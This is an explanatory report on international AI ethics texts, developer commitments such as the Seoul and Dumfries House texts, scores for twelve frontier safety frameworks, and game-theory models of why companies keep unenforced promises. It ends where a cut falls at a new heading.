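# How far international agreements and developer commitments build ethics into AI systems

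## The agreements, the promises and the route from text to software

Governments, companies and professional bodies have published hundreds of texts on how people ought to build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Some are agreements between states, some are promises that companies made to a government, and some are rules that one company set for itself. An early example was a robot ethics charter that the government of South Korea began in 2007; by January 2019 no final version had appeared online. The newest are the Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon helped to develop them. The texts overlap heavily in their aims, such as making AI fair, safe, transparent and subject to human control. Whether they change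 the software is disputed.

### Terms

*AI ethics* means the values that people expect an AI system and its makers to respect. One is fairness, which means, for example, that a tool that sorts job applications should not mark down equally qualified women. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, groups such values under five principles, including transparency and accountability.

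*Soft law* is an agreed text, such as the OECD's principles, that states expectations no court will enforce. In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Marchant (2019) uses the term more broadly, for anything that sets substantive expectations which government cannot directly enforce, including private standards and company principles. Company promises are worth treating separately, because the people who make them also control the product.

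*Hard law* is a rule with legal force: a statute, a regulation or a ratified treaty. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is hard law. A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise that a company makes without being legally required to. Fifteen AI companies made a set of eight such commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined a year later (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*).

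*Verification* means that someone other than the company checks whether it kept its promise, as when a university laboratory reruns a company's published safety test. *Enforcement* is the power to investigate a breach and impose a consequence for it. A data protection authority that can fine a company has this power, but a newspaper that exposes a breach does not.

### Four kinds of text

The texts differ in who makes them and for whom. States make agreements with one another. Companies make promises to governments. Sixteen firms did so in May 2024 (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit*), and six signed a White House accord in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Some companies also write policies for their own staff, such as Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (2022), which the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) updates. Technical standards come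 from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the engineering society IEEE. *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* (Pasqua) gives the dates of several of the best-known texts.

| Kind | Examples | Dates from |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements among states | OECD AI Principles (2019, updated 2024); UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (November 2021); Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (opened for signature September 2024) | Pasqua |
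| Promises companies make to governments | White House Voluntary Commitments (July 2023); Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul (May 2024); White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) | Wang and colleagues; Computer Weekly; Hiscott and Hendrycks |
| A company's own policies | Google's AI principles (June 2018); Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (2019, second version June 2022) | Marchant; Microsoft |
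| Technical standards | IEEE P7000 series (in drafting by January 2019); ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Marchant; Pasqua |

The Council of Europe convention is the only treaty in the table, and it binds only the states that ratify it. Some texts fit two rows. The Hiroshima Process code of conduct, for example, came from the G7 governments but is voluntary guidance that companies may endorse.

### From principle to product

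For any of these texts to affect a product, people have to carry it there. The expected route has six steps:

1. Principle: a group of states or experts names a value in general terms.
2. Specific promise: a company undertakes to do a particular thing for the sake of that value.
3. Internal requirement: the company turns the promise into a rule for its product teams.
4. Engineering task: the teams apply the rule when they select data, train the model, test it and decide on its release.
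5. Published evidence: the company shows what it did and what it found.
6. Outside check: someone independent compares the evidence with the system.

Transparency about a model's limits is easy to trace from text to software because documents exist for every step. It starts as principle 1.3 of the OECD text (2024), under which those who build or run AI systems should provide meaningful information about them, including their capabilities and limitations. An engineer who fully accepts this principle still does not know what to disclose, to whom or under what conditions. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) makes this point about transparency in general, and cites a survey in which people had particular difficulty turning ethics requirements into design measures. Transparency can therefore remain an undisputed principle that is never built into software.

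A specific promise leaves less room for interpretation. The White House promises of 2023 included public reporting on what models can and cannot do, so Wang and colleagues could derive an *indicator*, a specific question with a checkable answer: has the company published its model's limitations? Exemptions are the weak point at this step. The Seoul signatories need not publish information where doing so would, for instance, reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit for society, and a company that makes this judgment has an interest in the outcome.

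The third step is an internal rule, and Microsoft published one in full in 2022. Goal T2 of its Standard required product teams to identify the people who decide whether to use a system and the people who build on it, then publish documentation that both groups could understand. The documentation had to cover the system's capabilities, intended uses, limitations (including uses it was not designed or evaluated for) and the evidence of its accuracy. Teams had to review it every year, and sooner if the system's functions changed. Although detailed, Goal T2 is narrower than the OECD's principle, which aims at general understanding. It serves buyers and builders, but not, for example, a job applicant whom the system scores. Another goal in the Standard does cover people subject to such decisions, but it deals mainly with whether they can interpret the system's output.

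Where a company has no such rule, the work depends on individual employees who care about it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. The earlier studies typically described improvised efforts by individual advocates, while those from 2023 onwards more often described formal procedures and dedicated roles.

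At the engineering step, a team has to find a system's limits before anyone can publish them. Suppose a team has trained a speech-recognition system mostly on recordings from quiet rooms. The team will discover that the system works poorly in a noisy kitchen only if it notices the gap in the data or tests with background noise. It can then collect noisy recordings and retrain the model, or leave the model alone and document the limit. Microsoft's 2022 rules required teams to document how their data restricted the model's use elsewhere, to set release criteria and to record test results before release. Under several of the rules' goals, a team whose system missed its criteria had to consult reviewers and document a plan for managing the shortfall, which is a weaker requirement than a ban on release.

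A value can easily be lost between the text and the software without anyone deciding to drop it. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) notes that general frameworks rarely contain operational detail on data, training or monitoring after release. Deng and colleagues found that documentation, often absent before 2023, has become more routine, but that teams follow inconsistent standards, are unsure who is responsible for it and struggle to keep up as models change.

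Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed fourteen people who design or govern AI systems for use against human trafficking. Many had ethical commitments, yet some of their concerns were still narrowed, postponed or unrealised. Part of the problem is that choices that look purely technical can contain limits. Some systems treat certain features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, although the same features occur in advertisements for consensual sex work. A team that sees the choice of features as a data problem may never record it as a limit. Do-Ngoc and Carmel also argue that principles do not lead directly to practice, because people often work out what a principle means only when they encounter a particular dataset or user. The six steps fairly describe what signatories expect to happen but simplify how people develop these systems in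 practice.

Microsoft has since rebuilt its Standard, and its policy, engineering and research staff now jointly maintain guidance that translates the rules into engineering terms. By its own count, the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI features and products before release between July 2025 and June 2026. This figure is evidence of activity, but the number of releases that changed or stopped because of a review would be more useful.

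The fifth step is publication, often in a *model card*, a short document on a model's uses, tests and weaknesses. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) counts model cards among the tools meant to put principles into practice. A company can skip this step even after doing the work, or publish less than before. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored thirteen developers on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025, though the averages are not strictly comparable because the indicators and the set of companies changed. Still, some disclosure did decline; AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) also describes commitments and recent laws that rely increasingly on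 private rather than public disclosure.

An outsider who wants to confirm a published limit needs access to the model or enough detail to repeat the tests. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually disclosed that they had run evaluations, but often gave too little detail for anyone to reproduce them, and only some let third parties test models before release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the test questions can score well despite having the limit that the test should expose. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor the White House promises of 2023.

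### The case for promises, and the doubt

Supporters of promises argue that they can ease the competitive pressure to skip safety testing. If one developer spends two months testing a model for dangerous failures while its rival releases one untested, the careful firm loses customers, and both firms learn to test less. If both promise to run the same tests and keep their word, neither loses its place in the market by testing. Such a promise can also apply across borders more easily than a statute because, as Marchant notes, soft law is not tied to one jurisdiction. OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, for example, took on the same commitments on the same day under the Seoul text.

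Another advantage of soft law is speed. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) describes technology that affects society too quickly for legislators to protect people. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* contrasts soft law with regulation, which requires a lot of time and procedure. Events partly support this view. Marchant predicted in January 2019 that no comprehensive regulation of AI would arrive for some time, and the EU's came five years later. Microsoft added requirements for generative AI to its internal rules in 2023, a year before that law. Promises also let companies try different methods before a legislature chooses one.

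Voluntary commitments may later become law. Pasqua traces the AI Act's requirements on transparency and accountability to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the September 2026 accord also allows for codifying its steps into law. This is the best-documented part of the case, but the evidence only links one text to another and does not establish that any product changed while the text was still voluntary.

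One objection to these promises is that nobody is obliged to keep them. Wang and colleagues point out that a company can decline to sign, sign and do nothing, do only part of what it promised, or act in ways that no outsider can check. They add that a public promise may give the impression of serious action when nothing has changed. Marchant, who regards soft law as necessary, concedes that the "good guys" comply and the "bad guys" do not, and that vague wording makes compliance hard to measure. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

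*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) raises a stronger doubt, stating that there is little evidence that ethics frameworks have meaningfully changed how people design AI systems. It cites work from 2019, which predates every company promise to government in the table above and so cannot show whether those promises changed design. But it does put the burden of proof on those who say that the texts work.

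Developers could face pressure to follow a code even without a legal duty to do so. Marchant suggests that insurers could make compliance a condition of cover, that business partners could require certification, and that the US Federal Trade Commission could treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice. Some insurers had done something similar for nanotechnology, but for AI these were still proposals.

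### Evidence that could decide between them

If the promises work, companies that sign should change what their engineers do, and change it more than similar companies that did not sign. If the doubters are right, the documents will change and daily practice will stay as it was, a pattern known as *decoupling*. Several kinds of evidence bear on this, and each covers only part of the route:

- The wording of a text settles whether it contains anything definite enough to keep or break.
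- Theory can identify the conditions under which a company gains by keeping a promise that nobody enforces.
- Statistics from industries with older voluntary codes can compare members with non-members over many years, though their products were not AI.
- Scores of company records cover published evidence. A low score may mean that a company did nothing, or that it kept quiet about what it did.
- Tests of deployed systems examine the product itself, but do not reveal why it behaves as it does.
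- Interviews and surveys of developers come closest to the internal and engineering steps, and depend on what people are willing to report.
- Case reports record what a company did when a promise became expensive. They are few, and the dramatic cases attract the most attention.
- Enforcement records exist only where a promise has acquired legal force, and so offer a comparison with the voluntary period.

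A difference between signers and non-signers may not be caused by signing. Wan and colleagues found that signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher on transparency than other companies. Signing may have made them more open, or companies that were already more open may have found it easier to sign, which would be a *selection effect*. Records from before and after signing help to separate the two explanations, as would an experiment that assigned a code or a tool to some teams at random. But experiments of any kind are rare. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and two used controlled experiments.

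## What the texts oblige anyone to do

The first large studies of AI ethics texts compared their contents. In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Jobin, Ienca and Vayena examined 84 documents and found that they converged on five values: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. The documents differed on what these values meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice. Corrêa and colleagues studied 200 documents in *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023) and found a similar pattern of shared words and differing methods.

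Guidelines can use the same word and still disagree about what a model should do. Two may both call for fairness in lending, but in one, fairness may mean approving men and women at the same rate, and in the other, predicting repayment equally well for both. A model can meet one of these standards and fail the other.

National lists repeat the same vocabulary. In the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* of examples, the headings of Brazil's AI strategy match the OECD's principles almost word for word, and New Zealand's list also contains fairness, transparency and accountability. A Brazilian bill of May 2023 added full reparation for damage, which is closer to a duty because an injured person could claim it. Turning values into guidance also takes many more rules than there are values. Clarke (2019) derived 10 abstract principles and 50 more specific ones from 26 sets of proposals.

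### The main texts compared

Whether a text can constrain a company depends on whom it addresses, how specific its duties are, who checks compliance and what happens after a breach. The table compares the main texts on these points. Besides the texts already introduced, it includes the declarations from the AI summits in Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026), and the scientific panel on AI and yearly dialogue on AI governance that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025.

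| Text | Addressed to | Most specific content | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Governments, and those who build or run AI | Accountability for a system's proper functioning | The OECD follows national policies; nobody checks companies | No penalty |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Member states | No social scoring or mass surveillance with AI | States report on themselves | No penalty |
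| Hiroshima code of conduct | Developers of advanced AI | Eleven actions, including testing before and after release | Companies report on themselves through the OECD | No penalty |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | Measures to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | National oversight bodies and a conference of the parties | The state breaks international law; effects on companies depend on national law |
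| Paris and New Delhi declarations | Governments that endorse them | Shared aims | Nobody | No penalty |
| UN panel and dialogue | Governments | A yearly scientific report and a yearly meeting | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Seoul commitments | Companies that signed | Publish a safety policy; stop if risks stay above the company's own threshold | Nobody | No penalty |
| Dumfries House Principles | Developers in general | A human appeal in the most consequential decisions | Nobody | No penalty |

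The OECD's accountability clause, which Socitm's *Emerging principles* reproduces, makes those who build or run AI systems accountable according to their roles, the context and the state of the art. These qualifications are sensible, since a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool cannot answer for training data it never saw. But the clause does not specify who the hospital or the developer must answer to, or for which failures, so it would be hard to show that either had broken it.

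UNESCO's Recommendation is more definite in places. Its rule against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance is clear enough for an outsider to recognise many breaches. However, the Recommendation addresses governments, so the rule binds a developer only if a government imposes it.

The Hiroshima code addresses developers directly. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting scheme for it, in which companies answer a common questionnaire and the OECD publishes the answers. Readers can compare the companies' claims, but the evidence is self-reported.

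The Council of Europe convention is legally binding but applies to most companies only indirectly. Its duties cover public authorities and private firms acting on their behalf. For other private companies, each state must address the risks in a way that fits the convention's purpose, either by applying the convention's obligations to them or by taking other suitable measures. Two states that ratify the convention could therefore impose quite different duties on the same developer. States may also exempt activities that protect their national security. The convention takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members.

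The summit declarations and the UN bodies give developers nothing specific to do. Many governments, including China's, signed the Paris declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The UN panel may inform policy but has no mandate to prescribe it.

### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments are the most demanding of the voluntary texts. They apply to *frontier models*, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. According to the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promised to publish a *safety framework* by the next AI summit, in France. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for, which results trigger safeguards, and who decides. This promise has a deadline, and anyone can check whether a company kept it. By December 2025, twelve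 companies had published a framework.

The strongest clause commits a company not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the model's risks below certain thresholds. The company sets those thresholds itself, with input from "trusted actors", and could set them so high that it never has to stop. It also judges whether a model has reached them and whether its safeguards are sufficient.

The text uses the phrase "as appropriate" four times, to qualify the duty to assess risks before and during training, the use of test results from inside and outside the company, the home government's role in setting thresholds, and the sharing of confidential details with trusted outsiders. In each case the company judges what is appropriate. If a developer assessed a model before release but never during training, an investigator could not show a breach, because the developer may have judged an earlier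 assessment unnecessary. Another clause requires companies to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risk, "if at all", so a company could comply by explaining that none do.

Other parts give companies less discretion. It should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and companies must explain how they arrived at their thresholds. A company may change its approach as the science develops, but must give its reasons in public. Because the signatories accepted these requirements, their frameworks can be judged against them.

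### The Dumfries House Principles and the planned Manchester Compact

The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 are much less specific than the Seoul text. *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, lists all ten headings, including "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "AI should be safe, honest, and transparent by design". No company could breach the first, and the second contains no test of honesty or safety.

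Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), drawing on reporting by Politico, describes practical implications attached to each principle that are more definite than the headings. Under one of them, people should be able to appeal to a human when AI contributes to the most consequential decisions on health, justice, education or security. An outsider could check whether such an appeal exists, but the hospital, court or school using the system would normally have to provide it. The developer's part is to build a system that gives the human reviewer enough information to reconsider the decision, and a heading about accountability does not specify what that information is.

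Accounts differ on what the companies did. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories, citing the BBC. The Ditchley Foundation, which published the principles, describes people from the companies as participants who contributed to their development. It also quotes OpenAI's George Osborne welcoming the principles. D'Cruz (2026), in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*, reports that the King's Foundation, which hosted the September meeting, also thanks those who attended and contributed. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, says the principles have no list of signatories.

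On this evidence the companies are better described as contributors than as signatories, whom a critic can hold to every line of a text. A contributor can reply that it argued against a line and lost. The King acknowledged disagreement during the drafting.

The Ditchley Foundation states that the principles do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, and Thesis9 notes that no body checks whether companies follow them. They will probably serve as a reference point. For example, if a company that helped write them later sells a system with no way to appeal to a human, journalists can quote the text against it. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said engineers would still have to establish who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, test and monitor the system, and be able to intervene when it fails.

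British Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes that world leaders will ratify a wider agreement among governments at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office calls it the Manchester Compact and intends it to cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Independent checks would add most if they covered compliance. The Seoul companies promised outside testing of their models for severe threats, but none of the voluntary texts in the table requires anyone outside a company to verify that it kept its promises. The compact's legal form also matters, because G20 leaders usually issue declarations, which create no legal duties, while a treaty would require each state to complete its own ratification.

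### Scoring twelve safety frameworks

Because the agreements leave so much to the companies, the companies' own frameworks ought to supply the detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do. The researchers work at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. They assessed all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 resulting judgements, they published a score, the supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

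The criteria fall into four groups. Risk identification covers how a company finds out what could go wrong. Risk analysis covers how much risk it will accept and how it measures that risk. Risk treatment concerns its safeguards, and governance concerns who makes decisions and who oversees them.

Each score runs from 0% for a framework that does not mention the matter to 100% for one that meets the highest standard. A definite promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two colleagues then reviewed every score for consistency. Individual criteria have different weights, but the four groups count equally. Anthropic's overall score of 34%, for example, is the average of its group scores of 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%.

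| Developer | Risk identification | Risk analysis | Risk treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
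| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practice combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

For the last row, Stelling and colleagues took the highest score that any developer achieved on each criterion and combined them using the same weights. The resulting hypothetical company scores 54%, three times the median, so some developers had already published much stronger promises on individual criteria than is typical. The gap between the combined best and the median is widest in governance, where companies can copy board committees, risk officers and audits from banking or aviation. In risk analysis, even the combined best reaches only 39%, possibly because nobody has yet developed good methods.

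The 54% does not prove that one company could keep all these promises at once. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five that the researchers regard as leading in capability. Smaller developers may have good ideas that the leaders could copy. They may also find it easier to publish ambitious promises because nobody presses them to follow through.

The scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately used an aspirational standard from industries with decades of practice, so 18% does not mean that a company manages 18% of its risks. Small differences between scores also mean little. Meta finished one point above Google DeepMind in this assessment, but AI Lab Watch, an independent scorecard that also considers matters outside the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of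 G42, which came third.

### Missing limits on acceptable risk

A framework sets conditional rules that require safeguards of a certain strength if a model reaches a certain capability. To judge whether such a rule is strict enough, an outsider needs to know the company's *risk tolerance*, the most risk it will accept. Ideally this combines a probability with a severity, such as less than a 1% chance per year of damage above $500 million.

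No framework contains a tolerance of this kind. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no acceptable probability. For misuse, xAI sets a limit of more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it sets no tolerance for loss of control over a model. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but does not define the term. All twelve companies scored below 25% on this part of the assessment. None documented a process for setting a tolerance, although under the Seoul text companies should explain how they decide when a risk becomes intolerable.

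The conditional rules are often vague. Many take effect when a model provides "meaningful uplift", a substantial increase in someone's ability to cause harm, but do not specify how much counts as meaningful. One of OpenAI's thresholds is more precise. It applies when AI helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and this pace is sustained for several months. No company scored above 10% for measurable safeguard targets, such as a requirement that fewer than 1% of attempts to trick a model into dangerous answers succeed.

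The frameworks also concentrate on known dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Nine companies scored zero on searching for unknown kinds of risk before release, and the other three scored 10% at most. The median score on safeguards against a model escaping human control was 6%. Companies mostly described research they intended to do.

### Who decides, and by what standard

Two assessments of the same promise show why exact wording matters. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, records which elements each framework contains. Eight of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting a model's development, and nine had conditions for halting its deployment. Stelling and colleagues scored the strength of these commitments. No company scored above 50%, and eight scored 25% or less. Under xAI's version, the company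 "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if it considers the risks "material and unjustifiable". Someone who only counted clauses would record this as a promise to stop, although it only permits xAI to do something it could already do.

Executives generally make the final decisions. OpenAI's leadership decides whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards, although a board committee can review its decisions and the board can reverse them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer decide and then inform the board. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, which weakens any promise of independent testing.

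Some frameworks also tie a company's obligations to its rivals' conduct. Meta's highest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a dangerous capability that a competitor already offers might not count. The version of Anthropic's framework that the researchers assessed allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without them, on the reasoning that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to act.

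If several companies adopt such clauses, one careless release can lead them all to loosen their standards. That weakens the hope that shared promises would ease competitive pressure.

### Revisions that weakened promises

Two companies revised their frameworks while the researchers were working, and they compared the old wording with the new.

| Company and subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
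|---|---|---|
| xAI: reporting to law enforcement | Notify "immediately" | "we may notify" |
| xAI: outside testers | Commitment to external tests of safeguards | May give outside testers unredacted publications |
| Google DeepMind: AI that speeds up AI research | Acceleration measured against 2020–2024 rates, with doubling as an example | Acceleration measured against "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind: argument that a model is safe | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
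| Google DeepMind: who reviews decisions | Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" |

The xAI versions date from February and August 2025. Google DeepMind made its changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. Version 3.0 also allowed the company to consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it.

The changed wording does not establish that either company became less careful. Either might have found its earlier thresholds badly chosen, or simplified its public document while keeping a stricter internal one. But Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes, and the Seoul text allowed companies to change course only if they gave public reasons. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally and published an extensive explanation, so readers could at least evaluate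 its argument.

### Text, practice and the case for flexibility

The researchers say their scores measure documents, so a company with careful engineers but a short framework will score too low, and one whose staff ignore a detailed framework will score too high. For example, xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card despite a commitment to share test results. The method also doesn't measure whether a promised process is any good. A company can earn credit for defining a danger threshold and still set it too high to catch a dangerous model, or promise an audit and choose an auditor without the necessary expertise.

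Loose wording can also be defended. Nobody yet knows which tests reliably predict dangerous behaviour, and a company that commits to its methods in advance may have to keep using a poor test after a better one appears. Some critics argue that rigid commitments distort risk assessment by giving staff a reason to find that a model falls just short of the threshold. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexibility may suit a framework meant to help a company learn. They consider it a greater problem when outsiders rely on the framework to hold the company to account, as regulators increasingly do under the EU's code of practice and Californian law.

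Scientific uncertainty justifies some of the gaps in the commitments better than others. It is a fair reason for not promising a precise success rate for safeguards against a capability that no model yet has. It has little bearing on whether a company names the people who can stop a release, lets outside testers publish their findings, or explains why it changed "will" to "may" in its commitments.

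## Why a company would keep a promise that nobody enforces

None of the voluntary texts compared above sets a penalty, so a company that keeps its promise must have some other reason. Its managers may think the promise is right, or keeping it may be profitable. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can identify when keeping a promise is profitable. The example below treats companies as caring only about profit. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes this assumption as a kind of worst case, because AI companies' other motives mostly favour caution.

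### Two companies and a costly safeguard

Suppose two developers have each promised to let an outside laboratory test every new model for two months before release. Testing is expensive and delays sales. But customers buy more when they trust the models on the market, so each company earns more if both test than if neither does. The table gives one company's profit per release in arbitrary units. The figures are the same for its rival.

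| | Rival keeps testing | Rival drops testing |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps testing | 6 | 2 |
| Company drops testing | 8 | 3 |

In a single round, a company earns more by dropping the tests, whatever its rival does. If the rival keeps testing, the company earns 8 instead of 6, and if the rival has stopped, it earns 3 instead of 2. Both companies can work this out, so both stop and earn 3 each, though they would have earned 6 each if both had kept testing.

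A penalty can reverse the choice. A company gains 2 if it alone drops the tests, so the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection times the fine, must be at least 2 to remove that gain. If a regulator detects every breach, a fine of 2 is enough, but if it detects one in four, the fine has to be 8.

Voluntary promises carry no fine. However, developers release models again and again, which gives a rival the chance to respond. Suppose each company keeps testing until it learns that the other has stopped, and then stops for good. The outcome now depends on δ, the weight on the future, which is the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. It also depends on q, the chance that the rival finds out about a breach. (Profits vary for many reasons, so assume the rival cannot infer a breach from its own poor results.)

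A company that skips the tests once gains 2 immediately. With probability q the rival notices, and from the next round onwards the company earns 3 where it would have earned 6. Losing 3 in every future round is equivalent to losing 3δ/(1 − δ) today. Keeping the promise therefore pays if

2 ≤ q × 3δ/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ 2/(2 + 3q).

| Chance that the rival sees a breach (q) | Smallest weight on the future at which keeping the promise pays |
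|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 |
| 0 | Keeping it never pays |

Verification therefore matters even when nobody can impose a fine, because a rival can respond only to a breach it knows about. The weight a company puts on the future depends on its patience and on how likely it thinks the competition is to continue. If it believes there is a 50% chance that its next release will settle the market permanently, that weight cannot exceed 0.5, and keeping the promise is in its interest only if the rival would notice at least two-thirds of breaches.

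Vague wording, such as the Seoul text's "as appropriate", has much the same effect as poor detection, because a rival cannot be sure it has found a breach. Askell and colleagues note more generally that, without a clear agreement, there may be no bright line between keeping and breaking it. A rival may also allege a breach that never happened. Under the rule in the example, one false accusation would end cooperation permanently, which is why Askell and colleagues see strategic value in some forgiveness. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), on verifying limits to AI development, says that false findings could make agreement harder and regular renewal could make it easier.

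### When trust is enough

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, identify five things that make cooperation more likely. Four correspond to the figures in the profit table: a higher reward when both companies cooperate (the 6), a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone (the 2), a smaller gain from exploiting a cooperative rival (the 8), and a worse result when neither cooperates (the 3). The fifth is each company's trust that the other will cooperate.

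With these figures, trust does not help in a single round, because a company certain that its rival will keep testing still earns more by dropping the tests. But suppose large customers refuse untested models, so that dropping the tests while the rival keeps them earns 5 instead of 8. The company then does better to keep testing if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do the same. In that case, a public promise could make a difference without enforcement, provided the rival believes it.

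Outside pressure of this kind protects safety in other industries. Drug companies also compete to reach the market first, but Askell and colleagues think that regulation, liability and market forces keep them from lowering their safety standards to do so. They expect these forces to be weaker in AI, because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a model is and much of the harm falls on people who never bought it. They acknowledge that being first may matter less in AI than their argument assumes, which would give companies less reason to neglect safety.

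### Races for a prize

The two-company game leaves out that AI has more than two developers, that the winner may take most of the market, and that a disaster caused by one company could harm them all. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with a single prize. Each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster.

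Their formulas give high chances of disaster. In one case, two teams know nobody's skill, including their own, and consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If skill varies over the same range as safety, from 0 to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Halving the hostility between the five reduces it to 60%, which gives some support to agreements that only build trust.

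In this model, more information raises the risk. It rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams know their own skill, and it is also 67% if they know each other's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader with a close rival has a reason to skimp on safety. This is compatible with the lesson about verification, because it concerns knowledge of a rival's skill, whereas q in the two-company game is the chance of learning that a rival dropped its safeguard. A good verification scheme would show whether a company ran its tests and reveal as little as possible about how capable its model is. This is hard in practice, because tests for dangerous capabilities measure capability.

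In Armstrong and colleagues' paper, the teams also choose only once, so they can't respond to what they learn. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), two companies can change speed at any time, and secrecy makes breaking away more tempting. A company that can hide a new model from its rival for a while can build a larger lead before the rival responds. This implies that, for promises to hold, companies would need to disclose their internal models as well as the ones they sell.

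### Shared catastrophe

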